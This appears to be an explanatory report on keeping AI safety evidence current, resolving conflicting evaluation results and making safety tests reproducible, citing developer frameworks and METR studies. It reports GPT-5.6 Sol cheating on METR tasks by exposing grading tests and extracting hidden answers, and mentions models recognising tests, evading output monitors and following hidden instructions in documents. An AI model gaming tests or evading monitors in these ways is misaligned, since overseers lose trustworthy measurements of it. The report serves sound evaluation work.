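The policy included a safety buffer because a model might cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the danger starts at 600 units of effective compute and the warnings start at 100. In the worst case, a test at 99 units gives no warning. The next test is due at 396 units, where the model sets off the warning but is still below 600. A new prompting method that helped as much as 50% more compute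 would use up nearly all of the remaining gap, so the policy also needed the three-monthly tests.

If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated the capabilities of a model already in use, it would stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. This applies restriction by default to models that have already been released.

Anthropic's current policy relies on Risk Reports, which can take account of all four causes of staleness at once. But a recent report can still contain old evidence. The August 2026 report draws partly on evidence from earlier models, so readers need to know when Anthropic obtained each result and from which model.

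OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties testing to events. The company tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any updated or distilled model that shows an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. According to a footnote, if OpenAI has found a model to be below the High threshold, fine-tuned, distilled or quantised versions of it will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

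Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected in April 2025 that the company's updated safety framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He was still glad, overall, that the company had updated the framework. The Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, includes no reply from OpenAI to his criticism, and the framework's own list of changes doesn't include the removal of this requirement.

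The framework's text supports Adler on the main point, because it doesn't require a new test for each fine-tuned model. However, OpenAI has kept some tests of fine-tuned models. For example, if it plans to publish a model's weights, the framework suggests that testers fine-tune the model to see what an attacker could get out of it.

Under OpenAI's rule, the company may have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing, because staff can't easily spot an unexpected increase in capability without measuring it. A quick automated check on every updated model would solve most of this problem, with the full tests reserved for models whose scores had risen.

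Small updates can also add up. If ten updates each raise a model's score by 3%, no single one looks significant, but together they raise it by 34%. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the last fully tested version, not the one just before it.

Limiting safety reports to "frontier" models leaves another gap. Goldman and Kahn report that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

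### The EU Code and similar models

The EU Code of Practice comes closer to combining dates and events. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, a signatory must run light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it chooses and justifies. It can define these by time, training compute, development stage, user access or the tools the model can use. If the results, a serious incident or monitoring after release raise concern, the signatory must look more closely or carry out a full risk assessment.

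METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out how an imaginary developer might apply the Code. This developer runs light tests whenever effective compute doubles, after each phase of later training, and before it gives the model new tools or gives new teams access to it. It carries out a full assessment before the model goes on the market and after any material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or configuration, or in what it can access. It also does so when the assumptions behind its earlier decision to accept the risk change, so new prompting methods or new threats can trigger a full assessment.

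The Code lets signatories doing a full assessment reuse any parts of an earlier one that are still appropriate. This reduces the work of frequent reviews, but signatories have to justify why each reused part still holds.

OpenAI sets out its version of these duties in its Frontier Governance Framework. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it promises a new risk assessment and an updated report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. This partly answers Adler, since a fine-tuned model with materially different capabilities would now require an updated report. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model,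 so it could still miss the change in capabilities.

Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. METR's imaginary developer goes further and repeats the full assessment at that interval. Both allow three exceptions:

- The model has not changed since the last report. OpenAI looks only for material changes in capabilities, while METR's version also covers the model's tendencies and access to tools.
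- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that the developer has already assessed.

The exception for unchanged models covers the first two causes of staleness better than the others. An attacker may have learned to get more out of a model that hasn't changed in six months, and the developer would then have to rely on the separate duty to respond when its assumptions fail. The exception for an upcoming model depends on the release going ahead. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, customers kept using the older model.

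The exception for similar models saves the most work. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a model that qualifies can also be exempt from outside evaluation, and the judgement depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Relying on benchmarks is reasonable if they can detect the relevant difference, which saturated ones can't. In METR's framework, a model must be similarly safe for every identified risk to qualify, so a good match on chemistry can't make up for a large difference in hacking.

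A developer can also give an old result partial weight. Suppose an older model passed 3,000 trials without a failure, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.1%. A similar new model has passed 300, which gives a bound of 1%. If the developer counts each old trial as a tenth of a new one, the new model has the equivalent of 600 trials and a bound of 0.5%. The fraction reflects the developer's judgement of how similar the models are. The developer should set it before seeing the new results, and set it to zero for any claim that the changes between the models could plausibly have affected.

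### What can a trial of mid-2025 models support?

Slow tests can be out of date by the time their results appear. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models, and the other had the internet without them. The main outcome was completing the whole sequence of tasks, which 5.2% of the group with the models did, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

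Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have almost erased the difference. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the models may have made novices anywhere from about a fifth as likely to finish to nearly three times as likely.

The researchers also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which participants completed more often than the whole sequence. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a doubling. This estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

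The trial therefore couldn't rule out substantial help even from the models it tested. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The trial does make a very large effect less likely. If the models had made novices ten times as likely to finish, about 50 people in the first group would have succeeded instead of four.

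Even that reassurance applies only to mid-2025 models. Later models may know more and explain it better, and novices may have become better at using them. Evidence that a model has an ability usually applies to more capable successors too, but evidence that it lacks one doesn't. If Hong and colleagues had found a clear benefit, a developer could reasonably have assumed that later models would help at least as much, unless their safeguards were better. Since they found no clear benefit, a developer can't assume from their result that later models won't help.

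The trial's result for the group without language models is still useful as a rough estimate of how often novices succeed unaided, because it depends little on which model a developer has just built. The trial's design can also be reused with newer models. But the trial can't establish whether Astra belongs at OpenAI's High level for biology, which would take a study of Astra or of a model at least as capable.

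### Safety cases that update themselves

A written safety case describes the system as it was on the day the document was finished. Zhao's framework replaces the document with a set of linked records that software keeps up to date. Each record contains one safety claim, the method used to measure it, the result, the conditions under which the claim holds, the location of the test logs, and a hash of the tested file.

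The links show which claims depend on others. In Zhao's example, the claim that a chatbot is truthful depends on the accuracy of its documents and on how reliably it finds the right ones. The claim that the chatbot resists jailbreaks is separate and concerns the language model that writes the answers. If someone changes the documents, the software marks them as changed, follows the links to every claim that depends on them, and checks those claims again. It keeps the old jailbreak result because no link connects that claim to the documents.

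This makes frequent updates practical, but the software can only follow the links that people have drawn. If the new documents come from strangers, they may contain hidden instructions that make the language model misbehave. The old jailbreak result would then be out of date, but the software would still count it as valid if no one had linked it to the documents.

For some changes, the software calculates a new result instead of running a test. Zhao's chatbot starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and the company adds 2,000 rated 80%. The software takes the weighted average:

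(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is a fair estimate of the accuracy of the collection, but it may be a poor estimate of the accuracy users experience, because they might ask mostly about the new material. If half of their questions concerned the new documents, they would experience 87.5% accuracy.

Other claims become a different kind of claim once the model is trained. For instance, a company may have confirmed that its training data contains no personal information. Zhao treats the corresponding claim about the trained model as a new claim about how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data, which the company has to measure by attacking the model.

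Software can repeat any test that it can run and score, such as a set of jailbreak prompts or a check that the training run finished properly. It can also sample live traffic. The software alerts the engineers if the chatbot's error rate exceeds 3% and automatically restores the previous version if it exceeds 4%, so a rate of 5% triggers both. Restoring the previous version would probably not help here, because the users' questions caused the errors and that version would receive the same questions.

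Some evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, still can't be collected automatically. For matters that are hard to measure, such as an ethical review, Zhao suggests that experts sign a statement and that the gate stay closed without it. Zhao demonstrates the framework with a prototype and this one illustrative case, so it is unclear how well the framework would work for a large developer with thousands of linked claims.

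### A worked update

Suppose the company with the coding agent has since settled all five of its safety claims and released the agent to the public. It now retrains the agent's language model to write better database code, but doesn't change the sandbox, the backup software, the tools or the standing instructions.

| Safety claim | Evidence for the old version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
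| Commands stay inside the sandbox | Testers ran their own hostile commands, and none got out | Yes, with a check on hacking ability |
| Staff can stop the agent and restore files | Staff rehearsed it | Yes |
| The agent does not reveal passwords | Automated trials | No: repeat automatically |
| The agent ignores hidden instructions | Automated trials | No: repeat automatically |
| The agent refuses to write malicious software | Automated trials and attacks by experts | No: repeat both |

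The sandbox evidence still applies to the new model because the testers attacked the sandbox directly. If they had only observed that the old agent never tried to leave, the evidence would have been about that model's behaviour, and the company would have to repeat the test. But the attacks show only that the sandbox held against those testers, so the company should run a short hacking test on the new model and, if it scores clearly higher than the old one, ask stronger testers to attack the sandbox again.

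Retraining can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data is unrelated to security. The company therefore can't rely on its earlier test result for malicious software, although nobody meant to change that behaviour. When the experts retest the model, they should also use jailbreaks that have become public since their last attempt.

The automated tests take a night and the experts take two weeks. If the new model passes the hacking check and the trials on passwords and hidden instructions, the company can give it to staff and vetted customers the next morning. The public has to wait for the experts and keeps the old version in the meantime. The retraining has not affected the evidence for that version.

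## What should a gate do when results conflict?

When a developer repeats a test, or has somebody else repeat it, the results may disagree. Often both can be right, because the testers measured different things without realising it. A reviewer should check for this before deciding what the disagreement means for the release.

### Real and apparent conflict

The company with the coding agent faced a disagreement like this when the agent refused requests for malicious software in 98% of a contractor's 1,000 trials but 94% of the company's own 1,000. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the agent's true refusal rate were the same in both runs, the results would differ by more than 1.7 percentage points only about one time in twenty. With 50 trials in each run, a four-point gap would have been unremarkable.

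The difference may come from the tests instead. Kaur lists four influences on the rate of harmful answers besides the model itself: how the testers try to draw out harm, how they score the answers, what kind of attacker they imagine and how they choose the prompts. The company and the contractor should therefore compare notes:

- Did they test the same version, with the same safeguards switched on?
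- Did they use the same harness, meaning the same prompts, tools and scoring code?
- Did they count the same answers as refusals?
- Did they mean the same thing by "malicious software"?

Suppose the agent sometimes refuses a request but then writes half of the program anyway, and the contractor counted these answers as refusals while the company did not. The company can rescore the contractor's saved answers under its own rule, which takes hours and needs no new trials. If the contractor's refusal rate falls from 98% to the company's 94%, the scoring rules explain the gap and the results don't conflict.

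The company still has to choose a scoring rule. The stricter rule fits the safety claim better because even half a malicious program is useful to an attacker. The agent misses the 98% pass mark under that rule, so the safety claim, which was unsettled before the conflict was explained, is now refuted.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, more of the shorter tasks and fewer of the longer ones. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

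Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

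| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Sol could not have solved the task honestly |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Sol would have done as well on these tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Sol could have solved the task honestly, or cheating is part of the ability in question |

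One set of attempts can give very different results depending on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the testers discard those five attempts. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger, because the estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks.

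None of the three assumptions is reliable. Counting every cheat as a success can overstate a model's ability, and counting every cheat as a failure can understate it, because a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly if cheating is quicker. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the resulting interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

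The choice affects how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

The conflict is only apparent, since all three figures come from the same attempts by the same model. Repeating the test in the same way would probably produce three figures that still disagree, so the reviewer has to decide which treatment of the attempts fits the safety claim. If the claim is that Sol can't carry out long research projects by itself, 11.3 hours is the most reassuring figure, but partly because Sol cheated. A cautious reviewer would treat it as a lower bound on Sol's ability.

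If the claim is that Sol follows the rules it is given, the time horizon is irrelevant and the cheating is evidence against it. The same attempts can therefore refute one claim while leaving another unsettled.

METR judged Sol's ability from other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

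OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) went further and rated Sol below High in self-improvement, though High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. METR's conclusion doesn't establish the self-improvement rating, because a model below Critical can still be High.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) seemed to contradict this with an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate.

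According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They compared Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio of recent to earlier progress was closer to 1.3 or 3.

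METR's headline figure covers faster progress from any cause, whereas Anthropic's finding covers only the part due to AI. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR's main measurement was that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase, it alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is less than a doubling. METR's 95% interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so with the same 80% share, AI alone could have raised the pace to between 1.4 and 2.4 times its old level. METR's figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's finding, but they don't confirm it.

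The evidence also changed between September and November. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one of these models in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. The two figures may therefore differ partly because the data came from different dates.

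METR's result also depends heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the last ratio may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The choice of metric can also affect conclusions about the whole industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four capability metrics and tested which best predicted held-out data. Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, so a reviewer with only the fourth could have reached a different conclusion.

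People who ask how much AI speeds up research can mean several different quantities:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Effect of AI on how fast newly recruited open-source developers finished tasks in an experiment | About 4%, and possibly zero |
| Code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day in spring 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level |
| Total output of an Anthropic researcher | More than 2 times, under standard economic assumptions |
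| Anthropic staff's own estimates of their productivity | About 12 times |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

The first estimate comes from a study that METR (2026) reported in February. METR warned that the true effect could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from its sample. In July, METR (2026) calculated how eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. In one simple model, if coding took up half of the researcher's time before AI, total output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

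A researcher who gets 2.8 times as much done may not make the company's models improve 2.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Estimates that look very inconsistent can therefore all be roughly right.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, and a report that gives only "below 2" doesn't show how close the result is.

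METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

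Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised Anthropic's own analysis of where it stood against its policy. The two sides mostly agree on the rough size of the speed-up, and disagree more about whether it was large enough to trigger a warning. A gate needs a rule for estimates this close to a threshold. If Anthropic must show that it is below the threshold, a central estimate just under 2 with a wide margin of error isn't enough.

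### Why a split result is not neutral

When one test flags a danger and an equally good test finds none, the results usually don't cancel out.

Suppose that, before any tests, a reviewer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Two independent tests each catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, and the tests sort them as follows:

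| Results | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with these results is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag it | 36 | 2 | 94% |
| One flags it and one passes it | 48 | 86 | 36% |
| Both tests pass it | 16 | 812 | 2% |

A split result more than triples the reviewer's estimate of the danger, from 10% to 36%. The flag is stronger evidence than the pass. Dangerous models are 12 times as likely as safe ones to be flagged (0.60 / 0.05), but they are still 0.42 times as likely to pass (0.40 / 0.95). Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by both numbers gives the new odds:

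(1/9) × 12 × 0.42 ≈ 0.56

Odds of 0.56 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.56 / 1.56, or 36%.

The estimate would return to about 10% only after two further passes on equally good, independent tests, and would fall below 2% only after four. A developer that releases a model after one flag followed by one pass has therefore stopped testing much too early. The developer also has to report every test it ran, since anyone who keeps testing will eventually get some passes.

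A flag and a pass cancel out only when the tests miss dangerous models as often as they wrongly flag safe ones. If the tests raise many false alarms, a split can lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous. For example, if the tests catch 95% of dangerous models but also flag 30% of safe ones, one flag and one pass would lower that estimate from 10% to about 2.5%. A reviewer therefore needs to know both error rates before interpreting a split.

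The calculation also assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result should carry less weight if the model could have recognised the test. If the pass in the first example carried no weight, the probability of danger would be 57%.

### Four ways to respond

Under a **worst-result rule**, the developer treats the model as dangerous if any test flags it. This is simple and hard to manipulate, and it suits claims where a mistaken release would be catastrophic. With the two tests above, it would catch 84% of dangerous models and wrongly restrict about 10% of safe ones.

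The rule fails when there are many tests, as a long list of required claims does. Ten independent tests like these would flag 40% of safe models. Developers would have a reason to commission fewer tests, since another test could only hurt their case. For Sol, the rule would require using the figure of over 270 hours, which METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure.

It can also lead reviewers to misread a single failure. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%, and a test of 520 prompts finds one harmful answer. By Kaur's formula, that result favours the lower rate by about seven to one, because a model with the higher rate would usually have given more harmful answers. But if the claim was that the model could not give a harmful answer, one confirmed example would refute it.

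**A gate should weigh conflicting results by the quality of the tests.** This differs from averaging scores for separate safety claims, because all the results concern the same claim. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. It then fails a test that catches 60% of dangerous models and passes one that catches 90%. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and their errors are independent, the probability of danger is about 12%. It would be about 36% if the test the model passed also caught only 60%.

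METR judged evidence by its quality in this way when it studied Anthropic. It treated staff estimates of a twelvefold gain as very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls that people answered with little effort and because an individual's gain can differ from the company's. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

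Weighting fails when nobody knows how good the tests are, which may happen if few models are known to be dangerous. It also fails if the developer chooses the weights after seeing the results, so the developer should write down beforehand each weight and the reasons for it.

The developer can **run a deciding test**, one on which the competing explanations predict different results, such as OpenAI's retest of Astra on recent browser flaws. For Sol, METR could close the loopholes in its long tasks and run the tasks again. If Sol could no longer cheat, the three scoring rules would give the same answer. But finding every loophole would be difficult, and a model may find one that the testers missed.

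A test used to resolve conflicting results has to be much better than the tests that produced them. In the first example, a pass on a third test of the same quality would still leave a 19% chance that the model is dangerous. For a single pass to lower that chance below 2%, a third test with the same false-alarm rate would have to catch about 97% of dangerous models.

This approach fails if no such test exists or if the test takes too long. METR cannot observe Anthropic doing the same research without AI, so it has to estimate how much of the speed-up AI caused. Anthropic also finished training new models during METR's eleven-week study, so the pace METR was trying to measure may have changed before the study ended.

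The developer can **keep the system in a more restricted tier** until it finds out why the results conflict. It doesn't have to decide immediately which result is right, and the investigation may reveal a fault in the tests that would have affected later releases. This is usually the best response while a test to settle the conflict is under way.

The restriction can become indefinite if nobody is responsible for the investigation, or if the results conflict by chance and there is no other cause to find. The developer should name an investigator, set a date for a decision and state what it will do if the conflict remains unexplained. It should also require a test of any proposed explanation. For example, if the team suspects that the prompts were different, it should rerun the test with the same prompts if it can.

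A restriction also has to apply to the activity in dispute. Limiting customer access helps when results conflict on whether customers can misuse a model. But keeping the model from customers does very little when the conflict is over how fast AI is speeding up a company's own research, because the company's staff are the ones using the model for research. A gate for that risk would have to limit internal use or the training of the next model.

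## What makes safety evidence reproducible?

Safety evidence is reproducible when someone outside the original team has enough material to get the result again. The company with the coding agent could explain why its refusal rate differed from the contractor's only because the contractor had saved the agent's answers. If the contractor had reported 98% and kept nothing else, the company would have had to guess why.

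### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a result

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other people have obtained again. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses the word "artifacts" for the code, data and other files behind a result, and defines three terms:

- **Repeatability**: a researcher can reliably get their own result again.
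- **Reproducibility**: an independent group can get the same result using the original team's artifacts.
- **Replicability**: an independent group can get the same result using artifacts that it developed completely independently.

Older computing papers may use "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped its definitions of the two words that year to match the wider scientific community.

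A rerun has to match the original result only within a stated tolerance. sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide for conferences on computer systems, tells reviewers to rerun the experiments and check that the results fall within an allowed tolerance. Anyone setting a release gate needs to account for this tolerance. If the pass mark is 98% and the tolerance is two percentage points, a rerun that scores 96.5% would reproduce an original score of 98% but fail the gate.

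Repeating a test can show that the first result was luck. Reproducing it can also reveal mistakes in how the original team ran or reported it, and replicating it can reveal flaws in the test itself. For example, any laboratory could reproduce a model's score on a saturated chemistry test, but it would have to write its own, harder questions to have a chance of finding out whether the model was dangerous. Replication takes more work because somebody has to design a second test, so it makes sense to save it for the most serious claims.

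### What must stay the same?

To rerun a model test, a second team needs to know more than the name of the model and the questions.

| What to fix | Why the result can change | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One product name can cover several models | The exact version, and which safeguards were active |
| Prompts | A model may refuse one wording and answer another | The full text, including standing instructions |
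| Tools | A model can do more with a search engine or a way to run code | Tool versions, permissions, time limits and saved copies of web pages |
| Sampling settings | Models choose words partly at random | The degree of randomness, the length limit and the reasoning allowed |
| Number of runs | A team may report only its best or worst run | Every run, including any that crashed |
| Scoring | Two rules can give the same answer different marks | The scoring code, the rules and the version of any model used as a judge |
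| Human raters | Experts differ in skill and strictness | Their qualifications, instructions and rate of agreement |

Outside testers often can't choose which version of a hosted model they test, so if they try to repeat an April test in October, they may be testing a different system under the same name. The developer can prevent this by keeping the old version available to them.

A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even if the developer has changed nothing. Testers can remove the deliberate randomness by making the model always choose the most probable next word, but small rounding differences remain. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. On a computer that keeps 16 digits, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 1 gives 1. Servers process requests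 from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the sums. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally probable, and that can change the rest of the answer.

### Repeated runs and error bars

Suppose a test of dangerous knowledge has 200 questions, and the developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 82%. The model always answers 120 of the questions correctly and gets each of the other 80 right half the time. Its average score is 80%, but about one run in six will score above 82% by chance, so a developer that runs the test only once could either restrict the model or clear it.

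Averaging several runs helps, but only up to a point, because the 200 questions are themselves a sample of all the questions that the developer could have asked. The variance of the score is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / number of runs) / number of questions

The variance between questions measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and is 0.06 here. The variance within questions measures how much its answers to the same question vary, and averages 0.10. With one run, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Ten runs reduce it to 3.7 points, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 3.4. After ten runs, the developer would learn more from new questions than from more runs.

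An outside laboratory that reruns the same 200 questions has to allow for chance in both runs, though not for how the developer chose the questions. Two single runs of this test could differ by six points through chance alone. If the developer publishes a score with no error bar, the laboratory can't tell whether a six-point gap is a failure to reproduce the result.

### Has anyone tried?

A result that nobody has tried to reproduce deserves more confidence than one that a competent team tried and failed to reproduce. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a reassuring result is right, and an independent laboratory would reproduce it 90% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The probability that the result is right stays at 80% if nobody tries to reproduce it, rises to 95% if the laboratory succeeds, and falls to 33% if the laboratory fails.

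When a laboratory fails to reproduce a result, the reviewer should check whether it used the same setup and then treat the two results as conflicting evidence. If outsiders could rerun the test but nobody has, the developer can commission someone to do it. The developer might let staff use the system in the meantime and require a successful reproduction before the public release.

If the developer withholds the prompts or the model, outsiders can't rerun a test, however much time or money they have. A release record should distinguish such tests from tests that outsiders could rerun but haven't, and should list any requests for access that the developer refused. Otherwise a developer could avoid failed reproductions by denying access.

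### Are the most serious claims the hardest to check?

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. The paper calls this an "evidential inversion" because researchers in most of machine learning expect more openness as a claim becomes more important. NeurIPS is one of the field's main conferences.

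The paper ranks five kinds of claim. For a standard image-recognition result, which has fairly low stakes, researchers publish the code, the weights and a fixed test set. For the pass rate on a safety test, developers often publish only a summary figure. For a finding that a model gave experts no serious help with a weapon, they may publish a few paragraphs and no procedure. The last kind, the overall conclusion that a model poses little risk to society, has the highest stakes, and outsiders can hardly trace it to any method.

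In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues at Stanford scored developers on how much they disclose. Vishwarupe and colleagues report an average score of 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is, because it has memorized the answers, or safer than it is, if it has learned to refuse exactly the requests in the test.

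The Oxford researchers also cite work showing that comparisons of attack success rates across models are often invalid because the testers measured different things. Another study they cite found that models can answer harmful requests dishonestly in a way that gets past every monitor that looks only at the output. These findings are good reasons to distrust safety tests, but they support the inversion only indirectly, because a laboratory that reran a test distorted by a model's dishonesty might get the same wrong answer. A more direct check would be to try to reproduce a sample of published claims, from trivial to grave.

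Serious claims often involve dangerous material, which developers have reason to keep private. This explains part of the pattern, but it doesn't make the claims easier to check.

### Three disclosure tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues want authors to list every safety claim in a paper and state its scope. The scope covers the version tested, the test environment, the other software involved and the remaining uncertainty. A claim counts as a safety claim if the authors use it to argue that a model should be released, that it falls above or below a threshold, or that its safeguards are adequate. "The model scored 90%" would count only if the authors drew one of these conclusions from it.

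Each claim then gets one of three disclosure tiers, which describe who can see the evidence. These are separate from the release tiers, which describe who can use a model.

| Disclosure tier | When it applies | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, public | Publication would not materially raise the risk of misuse or other harm | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
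| T2, controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved independent auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| T3, restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | Nobody outside | Background only |

**Under this scheme, only evidence that outsiders can review can justify a release.** Authors may mention other evidence, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. They have to limit their claims to what the reviewable evidence supports.

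The proposal covers only what a conference publishes and explicitly excludes deployment, so using its tiers in a release gate extends it. A gate could treat a safety claim as supported for public release only if the evidence is in T1 or T2. If the evidence is in T3, the claim would remain unsettled and the developer would have to choose a more restricted release. Limited internal use might still rely on T3 evidence, because the company's own reviewers can see it. This would be a poor rule, however, for models that could cause serious harm from inside the company.

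The extension needs one exception. A danger found in a secret test should still be grounds for restricting a release, because developers have little motive to exaggerate the danger of their own models.

The paper includes an invented example of a T2 review. The claim under review is that a model stays below a threshold for help with weapons, based on 2,400 prompts that only a confidential panel sees. The panel finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The model that scored the answers disagreed with human raters on about 8% of a trial sample, the testers gave the tested model no tools for working as an agent, and nobody checked whether it recognised the test.

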